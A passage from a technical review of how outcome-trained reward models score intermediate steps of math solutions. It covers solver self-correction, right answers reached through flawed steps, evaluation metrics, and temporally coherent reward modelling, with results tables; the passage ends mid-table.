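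Havrilla and colleagues don't explain why the better-placed threshold failed to help. One likely reason is that a solver with a success rate near 50% leaves little overall imbalance to correct. Another is that balancing makes every trace start at about 0.5, exactly where they set the threshold, so a little noise is enough to flag a sound first step. The test may also have been biased against balancing. Its labels depended on whether the solver could finish, so valid steps on hard problems were more likely to be marked wrong, and a model that had learned which problems were hard would have matched those labels more often.

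### Solvers that repair their own mistakes

Unlike Llama 2, current reasoning models write long traces in which they double back, check earlier results and abandon approaches, all of which should raise *b*. If a solver notices and fixes an error with probability *r*, and then does as well as if it had never made the error, *b* is about *rg* and the gap is about *g*(1 − *r*). If the solver fixed every error, the gap would be close to zero and an ORM would have almost no difference to detect.

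Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, came close to measuring both quantities. They had each model write the first 100 tokens of a solution, asked a different large model to introduce an error, such as a misplaced decimal point or a swapped operator, and had the first model continue as though it had written the altered text itself. The table shows how often four models solved GSM8K problems normally (a proxy for *g*) and after the error (a proxy for *b*). The last column applies the formula above, again with half the prefixes flawed.

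| Model | Normally | After an inserted error | Gap in points | Information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% | 77.2 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 53.3 | 0.28 |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% | 28.8 | 0.11 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4% | 89.3% | 7.1 | 0.01 |

Command R7B, a small conventional model, is close to the competent solver that rarely recovers. DeepSeek-R1 has an even smaller gap than the imaginary repairing solver, and on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the gap shrinks to 1.9 points (91.9% against 90.0%). An ideal ORM for the worst model in the table would therefore be the best at exposing errors, while one for the best model would be nearly useless for that purpose.

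The same pattern appears in newer models. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) inserted wrong steps into the traces of nine open reasoning models, using only problems that all nine could solve. On logic problems, QwQ-32B still reached the right answer 99.8% of the time after one wrong step placed 30% of the way through the trace. After five wrong steps, with a paragraph of its own reasoning between each, it did so 99.1% of the time. The smallest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on R1's output, reached the right answer 63.4% of the time after one wrong step and 45.6% after five.

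They also let one model continue another's trace. After interventions ranging from wrong steps to irrelevant text, the 1.5B model recovered on 65.3% of problems when continuing its own traces and on 67.1% when continuing QwQ-32B's. QwQ-32B recovered on 97.1% when continuing the small model's traces. Recovery depended far more on which model finished the trace than on which one began it. An ORM's score depends on the solver in the same way, so the correct score for the same flawed prefix could be 0.65 from one solver's ORM and 0.97 from another's.

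When a solver repairs an error, an ideal score would drop at the error and recover as the correction appears. The drop may be short. Von Recum and colleagues found that expressions of doubt such as "wait" became much more common straight after an intervention and returned to their normal rate within about five sentences. An ORM could respond to the word "wait" in the trace, but by then the solver has already flagged the error.

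Self-correction also corrupts labels made by sampling continuations, which is how the stepwise ORM gets its labels. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) describes both failures from the first table. Correct steps look wrong when the model completing the solution is too weak to finish it, and wrong steps look right when the model later corrects them. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) tries to fix the second failure by having a language model read each continuation that reached the right answer. If the continuation explicitly reversed the step, it counts as a failure for that step.

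### How far the recovery figures can be trusted

Nearly all of these errors were planted, and a planted error may be easier to notice than one the solver would make itself, a limitation that Silver and colleagues acknowledge. The kind of error clearly makes a large difference. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) changed a number or an operator in one step of GSM8K solutions by Gemma 2 9B, a conventional model from Google, and only 3.9% of the continuations ended with a wrong answer. In Silver and colleagues' experiment, the larger Gemma 2 27B went on to solve only 12.1% of problems. This difference is too big to be explained by Jia and Mu keeping only the problems that the model had originally solved. More likely, many of their altered numbers were easy to ignore, since in 94.5% of cases the model continued its original reasoning without mentioning the change.

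The difficulty of the problem also matters. With the same kind of numerical change, Jia and Mu found that 64.5% of Gemma's continuations went wrong on multistep arithmetic. With errors expressed in words, they report 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. That figure is probably too high, since human annotators put the share at 24% in a random sample where the automatic labels gave 44%. A 7B model trained on R1's output went wrong in only 16.8% of cases on the same collection. Harder problems thus seem to lower *b*, which by itself would make errors easier for an ORM to detect. But they also lower *g*, and on problems the solver can barely do, *g* is so low that it can't be far above *b*, as with a weak solver.

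Recovery is also much worse when the solver has built a lot on the error. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) had models continue from a complete line of incorrect reasoning that ended in a wrong answer. The models had 7 to 70 billion parameters and were all trained on R1's output. Their accuracy fell steeply. Adding "But wait, let me think again" raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points on incorrect reasoning and on reasoning about a slightly altered question, but even then the models reached at most about half their normal accuracy. A weaker model wrote the starting text, so the experiment doesn't quite test whether models recover from their own mistakes. Still, the results suggest that *b* can be high just after an error and low a few hundred words later, in which case the score would fall well after the step that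 contains the error.

Evidence from errors that solvers made on their own is scarcer. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) took failed attempts by Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, at problems from the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition. It cut each trace at ten evenly spaced points and sampled 16 continuations from each. In the traces it plots, the success rate is high at the early cuts, then drops sharply and stays low. An ideal ORM's scores would show the same drop, so a self-correcting solver doesn't always produce uniform scores. But the paper used only failed traces, which excludes every error that the model went on to repair. It also didn't check whether the drop came at the first wrong step or only after the model had relied on that step for a while.

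There are no comparable measurements for the leading commercial models. Making them requires inserting text into the middle of a model's reasoning and letting the model continue. Yang and colleagues couldn't do this with OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet because the companies don't give users access to the models' thinking.

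## Right answers reached through wrong steps

A solver can also make an error, never notice it and still give the right answer, as in trace C. Every prefix of such a trace is labelled "correct", so training on more traces like it cannot teach the ORM to give a low score after the error. The ideal score for trace C fell after the subtraction only because 29 other traces with the same mistake ended in wrong answers. The ideal score would have been 0.5 if half of the traces with that mistake had ended in the right answer, and 1 if all of them had.

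### How wrong steps lead to right answers

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied solutions that reached right answers through wrong steps. The solutions came from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that they had trained on final answers alone, and the problems came from four sets of mostly competition mathematics. Four annotators reviewed the solutions, and the final count was 131 flaws in six categories.

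| What the solver did | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped a necessary condition | Divides by *x* without checking that *x* isn't 0, and the solution turns out to be *x* = 2 | 34 |
| Got the right number by coincidence | Cancels the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Generalised from a few cases | Checks *n* = 1, 2 and 3, then declares a (true) rule for all *n* | 21 |
| Jumped to the answer | Writes *x* = 1003 after several confused steps | 21 |
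| Assumed something unproven | Takes a triangle to be equilateral, which the largest one happens to be | 18 |
| Made an error that didn't matter | Finds *x* = −5 instead of 5, when the question asks for \|*x*\| | 15 |

The coincidences can be elaborate. One problem defines a process that reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up 2 units and reflects it in the y-axis. After six rounds the point is at (−7, −1), and the solver has to find its starting position. The solver should have undone all three moves six times. Instead it counted each move as a whole round, so it undid only two rounds and answered (−7, −1). This is correct because two rounds always return a point to where it was, but the solution shows no sign of using this fact.

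More than half of the flaws (73 of 131) are skipped conditions, hasty generalisations and unproven assumptions. In these cases, the solver claimed something true without justifying it. The rates below depend heavily on whether the grader counts that as a wrong step.

Mang and colleagues call the sudden jumps "miracle steps" and suspect that the model is remembering the answer. To test this, they had the model give only a final answer and collected its 64 most likely candidates. The right answer was among them for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the problem set. In one set, the AIME, answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the right one only 6.4% of the time. The candidates included the right answer for 83% of problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of problems with other flaws. This fits the idea that the model memorised some answers during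 pretraining, but Mang and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is only correlational. The model may also be good at estimating answers.

An ORM can learn to penalize some of these flaws from other traces in which they led to wrong answers. Cancelling digits gives the wrong answer for most fractions, and dividing by *x* without checking that it is nonzero loses a solution whenever *x* = 0 is one. If those failures are common enough in the training data, the score will fall at the bad step even in a trace where that step did no harm. But an error that never affects the answer produces no failures for the ORM to learn from, and neither does a jump to a remembered answer if the solver's memory is reliable.

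### How the answer format changes the odds

Guessing is another way to reach a right answer, and how well it works depends on the form of the answer. Let *s* be the share of traces with sound reasoning, *g* the chance that a sound trace ends with the right answer, and *b* the chance that an unsound one does. The share of right answers that rest on unsound reasoning is

(1 − *s*)*b* / [*sg* + (1 − *s*)*b*].

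Suppose that 400 of 1,000 traces are sound and that 380 of those reach the right answer. The other 20 might slip at the very end. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (Shukla, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes a model that works a problem correctly and then copies down the wrong option. If the question has four options and the 600 unsound traces choose at random, about 150 of them will also be right, and 28% of all right answers will rest on unsound reasoning. If the answer is instead a free-form number that unsound traces get right only 2% of the time, about 12 of them will be right, and that share falls to about 3%.

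The table repeats the calculation for easier and harder problems.

| Sound traces | Free-form number (2%) | Four options (25%) | Yes or no (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.5% | 6% | 12% |
| 40% | 3% | 28% | 44% |
| 10% | 16% | 70% | 83% |

On harder problems, lucky guesses make up a larger share of correct answers, even when guessing is no easier, because fewer traces are sound. If a solver reasons soundly 10% of the time and otherwise guesses among four options, most of the traces that an answer checker labels "correct" are unsound.

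*Gazal-R1* (2025) reports on a medical reasoning model whose reinforcement learning used only multiple-choice questions. The developers concede that the model could learn to produce correct answers without mastering the clinical logic. Free-form answers can also hide mistakes when different results lead to the same final answer. Mang and colleagues mention a problem in which the solver found a probability of 9/20 when the true value was 7/22. The question asked for the numerator plus the denominator, which is 29 either way.

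### Measured rates

Uesato and colleagues call the share of right-answer solutions that contain a wrong step the *trace error*, and they measured it for their own solvers on GSM8K. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) gives an early estimate for harder problems, using a 62-billion-parameter model called Minerva. Its developers read a sample of right-answer solutions to MATH problems and found incomplete or incorrect reasoning in about 8% overall, from under 5% on the easiest problems to 30% on the hardest. The rate was also about 30% on problems where only one of 256 attempts got the answer and majority voting had failed, which is consistent with the formula's prediction of a high rate when sound traces are rare.

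ProcessBench reports how often solutions with right answers contain wrong steps, at four levels of difficulty. Zheng and colleagues generated the solutions with Qwen and Llama models of up to 72 billion parameters.

| Problems | Solutions with the right answer | With a wrong step | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 200 | 7 | 3.5% |
| MATH (competition) | 500 | 94 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 161 | 32.2% |
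| Omni-MATH (Olympiad) | 500 | 259 | 51.8% |

The share of correct-answer solutions containing a wrong step rose with difficulty for every solver, and no solver had an unusually high rate. If an ORM were trained on the hardest set, about half of the solutions it was trained to approve would therefore contain at least one wrong step.

These figures may be too high, because the annotators counted missing justifications as errors and the language model that judged the final answers may have accepted some wrong ones. They may also be too low, because the annotators disagreed more often about flawed solutions, so the solutions Zheng and colleagues discarded for lack of agreement were probably flawed more often than the ones they kept.

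Guessing can't explain the Omni-MATH rate. If the solvers got 30% of those problems right, a trace error of 51.8% would mean that about 18% of their flawed solutions reached the right answer, nine times the 2% assumed above for free-form numbers. Most of the flawed solutions that reached the right answer probably contained a gap or an error that didn't affect the answer.

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) supports this explanation with evidence from newer models. It covers solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. Each question required an exact answer and several steps of reasoning. Physicists annotated about three-quarters of the 237 solutions, two language models debated all of them, and the lead author settled the disagreements. Of the 154 solutions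 with the right answer, 24 (16%) contained an error.

Yeadon and colleagues then checked what each of the 24 errors did:

- Eight were in an approach the model abandoned, or the model corrected them before its conclusion.
- Seven were in side remarks.
- Seven were numerical or algebraic slips too small to change the answer.
- Two broke the argument for the answer.

One of the last two questions asked how many eigenvalues (characteristic values of an equation) lie below 14. The model wrongly claimed that the non-zero ones come in identical pairs. The supposed pair was two different values, about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so the count was right. The other question asked whether fitting a mute to a violin raises or lowers a resonance frequency. The model argued that the *amplitude* falls and answered "down", which is also true of the frequency. Both questions required exact answers,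 but a small count and a choice between up and down are easy to get right by luck.

If only errors that break the argument count, the rate drops from 16% of right answers to 1.3%, or two solutions. The argument also failed in the 83 solutions with wrong answers, so 2.4% of the 85 failed arguments still led to the right answer. That is close to the 2% in the free-form example, although two cases are too few to establish a rate. The 24 solutions behind the 16% figure are also uncertain. The lead author had to decide the label in 16 of them, and the people setting the labels knew the correct answers, which may have made subtle errors easier to miss.

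Much of the difference between these studies comes from how they define an error. Yeadon and colleagues counted any false statement, even one the model later corrected, but not plausible claims that merely lacked support. Annotators for *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) counted omitted steps but could ignore minor errors that didn't affect the answer. *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) scored reasoning mainly by how many steps of a standard solution it covered, and gave very low scores to 66 of 996 traces with right answers (6.6%).

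Mang and colleagues report much higher rates for leading models of 2025, but on 32 questions chosen because their own small model's right answers to them had all been unsound. The reasoning was flawed in 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude Sonnet 4's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. These rates are not typical because of how the questions were chosen, but they show that stronger models can make some of the same mistakes.

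An answer checker can also be wrong about the answer. Yeadon and colleagues reviewed 99 questions closely and judged 16 of the official answers incorrect or physically defective. If a solver had reproduced one of those answers, the checker would have labelled its mistaken solution "correct" from the first step to the last.

### Why knowing the answer does not expose these errors

Access to the right answer may not help a verifier find these errors. Yeadon and colleagues asked eight language models to find the first false step in the physics solutions, with and without the correct answer to each problem. When a solution's answer was wrong, providing the correct answer raised the share of flawed solutions that the models flagged by 30 percentage points on average. For the 24 flawed solutions with right answers, the share fell by 8 points, although with so few cases the true effect could be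 zero. The models' instructions included a warning that a right answer can follow a false step.

Comparing final answers would score well at error detection on this dataset without locating any wrong steps. It would flag 83 of the 107 flawed solutions and none of the sound ones, for an average accuracy of 89% across the two groups, but it would miss all 24 flawed solutions with right answers.

Yeadon and colleagues also told seven of the models that a solution's wrong answer was correct. In 177 cases, a model had found the exact first error when it was shown no answer. In 98 of those cases, the same model judged the solution error-free when told the answer was correct.

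In *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested four language models on solutions with three broad kinds of planted error. Supplying the correct answer similarly made no significant difference to how well the models found the wrong steps in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and kind of error.

### Open-ended mathematics

The final line of a proof gives almost no evidence about whether the earlier steps are valid. The problem already states the conclusion, so any finished attempt can reach it, and *b* in the formula is 1. An ORM trained on whether the last line was right would have only examples labeled "correct".

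*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu et al., 2025) introduces a benchmark for this kind of mathematics. It draws on 80 recent problems from competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam, with 200 selected solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. About 78.5% of the solutions are to open-ended problems. Human experts spent more than 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps and judged 1,080 correct and 780 incorrect. They also marked a step as incorrect if it relied on an earlier mistake, so step 3 of trace B would fail even though its division is valid. Many of the 780 incorrect steps therefore inherited an earlier error, and the number of separate mistakes is smaller.

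More than half of Claude Sonnet 4's steps were correct, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct throughout. If all 72 had been finished proofs, a check of the conclusion would have passed them all, 94% of them wrongly. *Brains vs. Bytes* (2025) avoids this problem by having evaluators grade the reasoning in Olympiad solutions and record the final answer separately.

Many of the errors are difficult to catch even for a verifier that reads the steps. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that two expressions were equal at a single point and then treated them as equal everywhere. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 divided a proof into cases and left one out. The open model Seed-OSS-36B accepted both steps. Pandit and colleagues tested 29 verifiers, all PRMs or prompted language models rather than ORMs, and found that the weaker language models approved nearly every step. Llama 3.3 70B had an F1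 of 58.0 on ProcessBench but only 2.5 in their test, where GPT-5 scored 69.7.

### When these errors matter

One defense of final-answer labels is that most of these errors are rare or harmless when answers are hard to guess and only the answer matters. This is largely right for short arithmetic. Only 3.5% of the right answers to GSM8K problems in ProcessBench came with a wrong step, so a "correct" label is nearly always true of the steps as well. The physics results extend this defense to much harder questions, since only 2 of 154 right answers rested on a broken argument. The other 22 errors would not have mattered to someone who needed only the number.

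An error that is harmless to the user can still be a problem for an ORM used to find errors. The less an error affects the answer, the less the ORM can learn about it from the labels. A side remark that is false in every trace but never changes a result would score as high as a true one.

The reply fails for hard multiple-choice questions, where lucky answers are common, and for proofs, where the task is to give the reasoning. It also fails in teaching, since a pupil who learns from 16/64 = 1/4 to cancel matching digits will conclude that 26/63 is 2/3. Shukla and colleagues similarly point out that when errors cancel out, a small change to the problem can make the same method give a wrong answer.

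People also use a model's reasoning to decide whether to believe its answer. Ling and colleagues cite financial analysis, medical treatment and legal advice as areas where the quality of the steps matters as well as the conclusion. A doctor considering a suggested diagnosis has no answer key and may have only the model's explanation to go on. If the explanation contains a misread test result but the diagnosis happens to be right, the patient may not be harmed this time, but the doctor has a false reason to trust the model.

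## What outcome-trained models score in the middle of a solution

An ideal ORM gives sound and flawed prefixes nearly equal scores only when the solver rarely succeeds, repairs its errors, or makes errors that don't affect the answer. A trained ORM can depart from this ideal by failing to lower its score after an error that ruins the solution, or by changing its score sharply when nothing important has happened.

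Published descriptions disagree about how real ORMs score intermediate steps. *Reasoning Language Models* (2025) calls the scores "overly pessimistic", because a later mistake can hide that earlier steps were right. The label on a single failed trace is too pessimistic in this way, but an ORM trained on many traces can average out the effect. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) shows a case where the scores are volatile and poorly match whether the steps are correct. *SAPO* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows one where nearly all the scores are high.

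### What would count as uniform

"Near-uniform" can describe two different faults: scores that barely vary, and scores that don't help distinguish sound steps from flawed ones. If a model scored every sound step 0.62 and every flawed step 0.60, its scores would barely vary, but a threshold of 0.61 would catch every error. Scores drawn at random between 0 and 1 would vary widely but would be useless for finding errors.

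*Pairwise accuracy* measures the information in a model's scores without requiring a threshold. A researcher takes pairs of responses to the same prompt, one known to be better, scores the first half of each response and counts how often the better one scores higher. Random scores get 50%, as do constant scores if ties are broken by a coin flip. Because both responses answer the same prompt, differences in difficulty between prompts can't raise the accuracy. However, the test measures how well scores predict the result, not whether they mark an error, and even the best possible predictor may fall well short of 100%. If the deciding flaw were equally likely to fall anywhere in the response, only half of the pairs would show it by the midpoint, and guessing on the rest would limit accuracy to about 75%.

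A related measure, *AUROC*, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct solution scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. It also has a baseline of 50%, but the two solutions usually come from different problems. A model can therefore get a high AUROC by giving lower scores to solutions to hard problems, without assessing the steps.

*Step accuracy* is the share of steps whose score falls on the correct side of a threshold, usually 0.5. A model can do well on this measure by giving every step the same score. A constant 0.9, for example, would have been correct on about 74% of the steps labelled in the main phase of PRM800K. Havrilla and colleagues' figures of 0.73 to 0.85 for ordinary ORMs are more informative because their test labels were roughly balanced. Agreement with human labels is step accuracy calculated with labels from people, so it has the same weakness.

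### Models trained only on the last token

The strongest evidence of noise comes from reward models that developers train to compare whole responses. The training data consists of pairs in which a person or a language model has preferred one response. If *r*(*w*) and *r*(*l*) are the scores at the last token of the preferred and rejected responses, the usual *Bradley–Terry* loss is

loss = −log σ(*r*(*w*) − *r*(*l*)),

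where σ turns the difference between the scores into a probability that the first response is better. Scores at earlier tokens don't appear in the loss. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) proves that a model trained in this way may give partial responses arbitrary scores. The theorem establishes only what the loss permits, and a trained network could still produce sensible scores along the way.

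Nikulkov trained reward models from seven base models on 90% of a public set of about 80,000 preference pairs and tested them on the rest. He then trained a second version of each with two extra loss terms, a method he calls temporally coherent reward modelling. The table gives pairwise accuracy at the end of the response and halfway through it. The jump columns give the root-mean-square change in score from one token to the next, calculated from his mean squared figures.

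| Base model | End, standard | Halfway, standard | Halfway, extra terms | Jump, standard | Jump, extra terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.9% | 48.0% | 63.5% | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 86.5% | 52.3% | 57.6% | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.3% | 50.4% | 78.1% | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.3% | 52.0% | 74.3% | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6% | 51.1% | 84.7% | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3 14B | 93.2% | 60.1% | 88.7% | 1.3 | 0.1 |
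| Qwen3 32B | 93.5% | 60.1% | 88.9% | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The standard models' scores halfway through a response are nearly useless for comparing responses, but they vary considerably from token to token. The Llama model's score typically changes by 3 points between neighbouring tokens. A 3-point difference between the final scores of two responses would mean 95% confidence that the higher-scoring one was better.

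The two largest models do somewhat better than chance. With about 8,000 test pairs, the standard error is roughly half a point, so 60.1% is clearly above chance. Smaller differences are less reliable, since the standard Llama model scored 51.1% in the main comparison and 53.4% in a separate experiment. Nikulkov also tested the Llama model with every combination of three training sets and three test sets, and its accuracy halfway through a solution stayed between 48.9% and 53.8%.

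Standard reward models are also poor starting points for predicting reward during reinforcement learning. PPO, a widely used training algorithm, requires a value model that predicts the final reward at each token, which developers can initialize as a copy of the reward model. Nikulkov found that such a copy took 20 to 30 training steps to become accurate, whereas his modified model was accurate from the first step. Using one frozen copy as both the reward model and the value model cut peak memory by 27% and the time per step by 19%.

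### Why other studies find useful partial scores

Some results seem to contradict this. *InCo-DPO* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.81 between the reward model ArmoRM's scores for the first 100 tokens of a response and its scores for the whole response. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) used 50 prompts and a different reward model, and also finds that partial and final scores correlate, more strongly as more of the response is scored.

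The way the researchers obtained the partial scores may be part of the explanation. Nikulkov took the model's output at a token in the middle of the response, where the model had never been trained to give a score. The reward model in *Adaptive Blockwise Search* is based on DeBERTa, a network that processes a text all at once and gives it one score, so it treats a partial response as a short complete one. The model was trained to score complete texts, including bad and abrupt ones.

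These correlations are also an easier test than pairwise accuracy. If some prompts get high scores whatever the response, partial and final scores will correlate even when the model can't rank two responses to the same prompt. In *InCo-DPO*, some responses were shorter than 100 tokens, so their "partial" and final scores were identical. *From Outcomes to Processes* (2025) is less favourable, arguing that reward models trained on full responses score partial ones inconsistently, and that the gap in reward between responses is smaller for short prefixes.

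Preference data mostly concerns helpfulness and style, but some evidence comes from mathematics. In *Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models*, Nath, Slack and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on pairs of right and wrong solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems, again with a loss only on the final score. They then used it to score increasingly long portions of 50 solutions from each dataset and calculated AUROC at each length. The AUROC varied erratically as the portions grew. It improved more steadily for a second model, trained with an extra loss that made its internal states similar at different points of a right solution.

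This is closer to an ORM than Nikulkov's experiment was, because the preferred solution in each pair was the one with the right answer. But with only 50 solutions, 25 right and 25 wrong, an AUROC of 0.75 has a margin of error of about ±0.14, which could explain much of the variation. The result agrees with Nikulkov's but adds little evidence for it.

### Training the intermediate scores

Nikulkov's extra terms give every token a target. The *lookahead* term penalises the squared difference between each intermediate score and the final one. The *smoothness* term penalises the squared difference between each score and the next. For a response with tokens 0 to *K* and scores *r*₀ to *r*_K, the full loss adds

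0.01 × Σₖ (*r*ₖ − *r*_K)² + 0.1 × Σₖ (*r*ₖ − *r*ₖ₊₁)²

for each response in the pair, with both sums running from *k* = 0 to *K* − 1. In both terms, training treats the later score as fixed and adjusts only the earlier one. Otherwise the model could reduce the penalty by pulling its final score towards its poor intermediate ones. Nikulkov found that final accuracy deteriorated faster when he let the lookahead term do this.

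The extra terms raised halfway accuracy in every model, to 88.9% in the largest, and left final accuracy within 0.6 points of the standard version. If the decisive flaw were equally likely to fall anywhere in a response, halfway accuracy could not exceed 75%. In this dataset, then, the better response must usually be apparent from the first half, perhaps from its tone, its format or how directly it answers. A mathematical solution can be correct until its last line, so these figures don't carry over to finding errors in reasoning.

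Experiments with one term at a time show that flatter scores are not necessarily much more informative. With the smoothness term alone at a weight of 0.1, the Llama model's mean squared jump fell from 7.98 to 0.05, but its halfway accuracy rose only from 53.4% to 61.1%. A weight of 3 raised halfway accuracy to 82.1% but lowered final accuracy by about one point. The lookahead term alone reached a halfway accuracy of 80.3%, even though its mean squared jump was ten times that of the smoothness term at a weight of 0.1.

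The modified scores appear to change too little in response to what the model has already processed. Nikulkov compared each intermediate score with the change from that score to the final one. For an ideal forecast the two would be uncorrelated, but he found a positive correlation, which means that above-average scores tended to rise further. He concludes that the model doesn't use all the information available.

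He gives two examples in which the modified model's score falls at a definite error. In the first, a response listing the first ten Fibonacci numbers gives 10 instead of 8. The standard model's scores fluctuate throughout, while the modified model's score drops sharply at the wrong number and partly recovers over the correct ones that follow. In the second, a solution to an algebra problem goes from 2*y* = 2 to *y* = 2, and the score is steady until that step, where it falls. Both examples are hand-picked, so the better test is ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first wrong step. The table gives F1 scores for the Llama version and for some PRMs trained on step labels.

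| Model | Training labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modified Llama 3.1 8B | Preferences | 30.1 | 24.6 | 21.3 | 18.0 | 23.7 |
| Modified Llama 3.1 8B | Final answers | 68.9 | 47.7 | 34.8 | 28.3 | 44.9 |
| RLHFlow PRM, Llama 3.1 8B | Steps | 50.4 | 33.4 | 13.8 | 15.8 | 28.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Steps | 82.4 | 77.6 | 67.5 | 66.3 | 73.5 |
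| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Steps | 87.3 | 80.6 | 74.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 |

An average of 44.9 is far above what random guessing would produce. A verifier that passed half of all solutions at random and picked one of ten steps at random in the rest would find the right step in 5% of flawed solutions and pass 50% of sound ones, for an F1 of about 9. The model trained on final answers did much better, and it also beat a PRM of the same size from the same base model. The preference-trained version scored below that PRM, but far enough above the random verifier to suggest a weak signal.

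The model trained on final answers still trailed the best PRMs by a wide margin. The 72-billion-parameter PRM is nine times as large, but size explains little of the gap, since the 7B version averages only 4.8 points less. Qwen's mathematical base model probably explains some of it. The gap also grows with difficulty, from 18 points on GSM8K to 43 on Omni-MATH. Final-answer labels should become less informative as errors in the reasoning become more common, which would widen the gap, but harder problems also demand more mathematical ability from the verifier.

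Nikulkov classified steps by how much the score changed from the previous step, rather than by whether the score was low. He tried a simple difference and two variants. He chose the variant and threshold that did best on the GSM8K subset, as Zheng and colleagues had, so the GSM8K figure is slightly inflated. His comparison shows that final-answer labels can support error-finding, but it doesn't include a standard reward model, so it doesn't show how badly a model trained only on the last token would do.

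### Models trained on every step

An ORM in the original sense is trained with the outcome label as its target at every step. Maystre, Barello and colleagues (2025), in *Incremental Sequence Classification with Temporal Consistency*, point out that this target is noisy early in a sequence, when much of what decides the outcome hasn't happened yet. They instead train the model to match its own prediction at the next token, and use the true label only at the end. Nikulkov's smoothness term works the same way.

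Maystre and colleagues show the benefit of learning step by step in a toy process with several layers of *W* states, where each move leads to a random state in the next layer. Averaging the outcomes of sequences that began in one state uses only 1/*W* of the data. Learning step by step uses nearly all of it, because sequences from different starting states cross later on, and this makes the squared error *W* times smaller. Text prefixes never cross, because once two prefixes differ, all their continuations differ too. If a model scored each prefix separately, both methods would give exactly the same estimate. Any gain with language models must therefore come from the network treating similar prefixes alike, and Maystre and colleagues acknowledge that their theory no longer strictly applies there.

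They do report that their verifiers were better at separating right from wrong GSM8K solutions after only a few tokens. Few mistakes can have occurred by then, so the early signal probably reflects how hard the problem is or which approach the solver has chosen. The gain is therefore evidence of better forecasting rather than better error detection.

Uesato and colleagues made the most direct comparison between an ORM and human judgements of steps. They converted the ORM's output at each step into a prediction of "correct" or "incorrect", using a validation set of 162 traces with 913 steps. The predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time and with the outcome labels 77% of the time, although the ORM was trained only on outcome labels.

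A constant output probably doesn't explain this pattern. If the ORM had labeled every step incorrect, it would have agreed more with the outcome labels than with the human step labels, because the outcome labels mark more steps in failed traces as incorrect. If it had labeled every step correct, 77% agreement with the outcome labels would mean that 77% of the steps came from traces with right answers. That is very unlikely, because Uesato and colleagues annotated only problems on which the solver's most common answer was wrong.

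The result is less striking than it sounds, for two reasons. First, no model can predict from a correct first step that the trace will fail, so the highest possible agreement with outcome labels is well below 100%. Second, the human labels in every failed trace change from "correct" to "incorrect", so a model whose scores tended to fall as a trace went on would partly match them without detecting any errors.

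Uesato and colleagues repeated the comparison on the last step alone, where a trend over the trace can't help. The two kinds of label differ there only when the answer is right but an earlier step is wrong, as in trace C. The ORM again agreed more with the human labels, so it must have rejected more of these traces than it accepted, even though its training labels for such traces are all "correct". But a set of 162 can't have contained many of them, and the ORM might have rejected some because the problems were hard for the solver.

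### Choosing solutions with fewer wrong steps

Using the ORM to choose solutions gives better evidence that it responded to the steps. Uesato and colleagues sampled 96 traces per problem. With majority voting, they took the most common answer and randomly picked one of the traces that reached it. With the ORM, they added up the scores of the traces that reached each answer, took the answer with the highest total and kept its highest-scoring trace. Because the traces in that last choice all have the same answer, the answer can't influence which one is kept.

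The solvers were versions of a 70-billion-parameter model. Some had been trained on GSM8K's human-written solutions, and others began with only five worked examples in the prompt. Each round of reinforcement learning sampled traces, selected some and trained the solver on them. "RL on final answers" selected traces with the right answer, "RL with an ORM" selected the trace the ORM scored highest, and "RL with a PRM" used a PRM to choose each step of a trace. Two people judged the steps of each trace, and the range in the table runs from errors both found to errors at least one found.

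| Solver | Chosen by | Trace error | Range | Wrong final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 11.4% | 4.8–18.0% | 22.3% |
| Human-written solutions | ORM | 4.4% | 0.6–8.3% | 14.8% |
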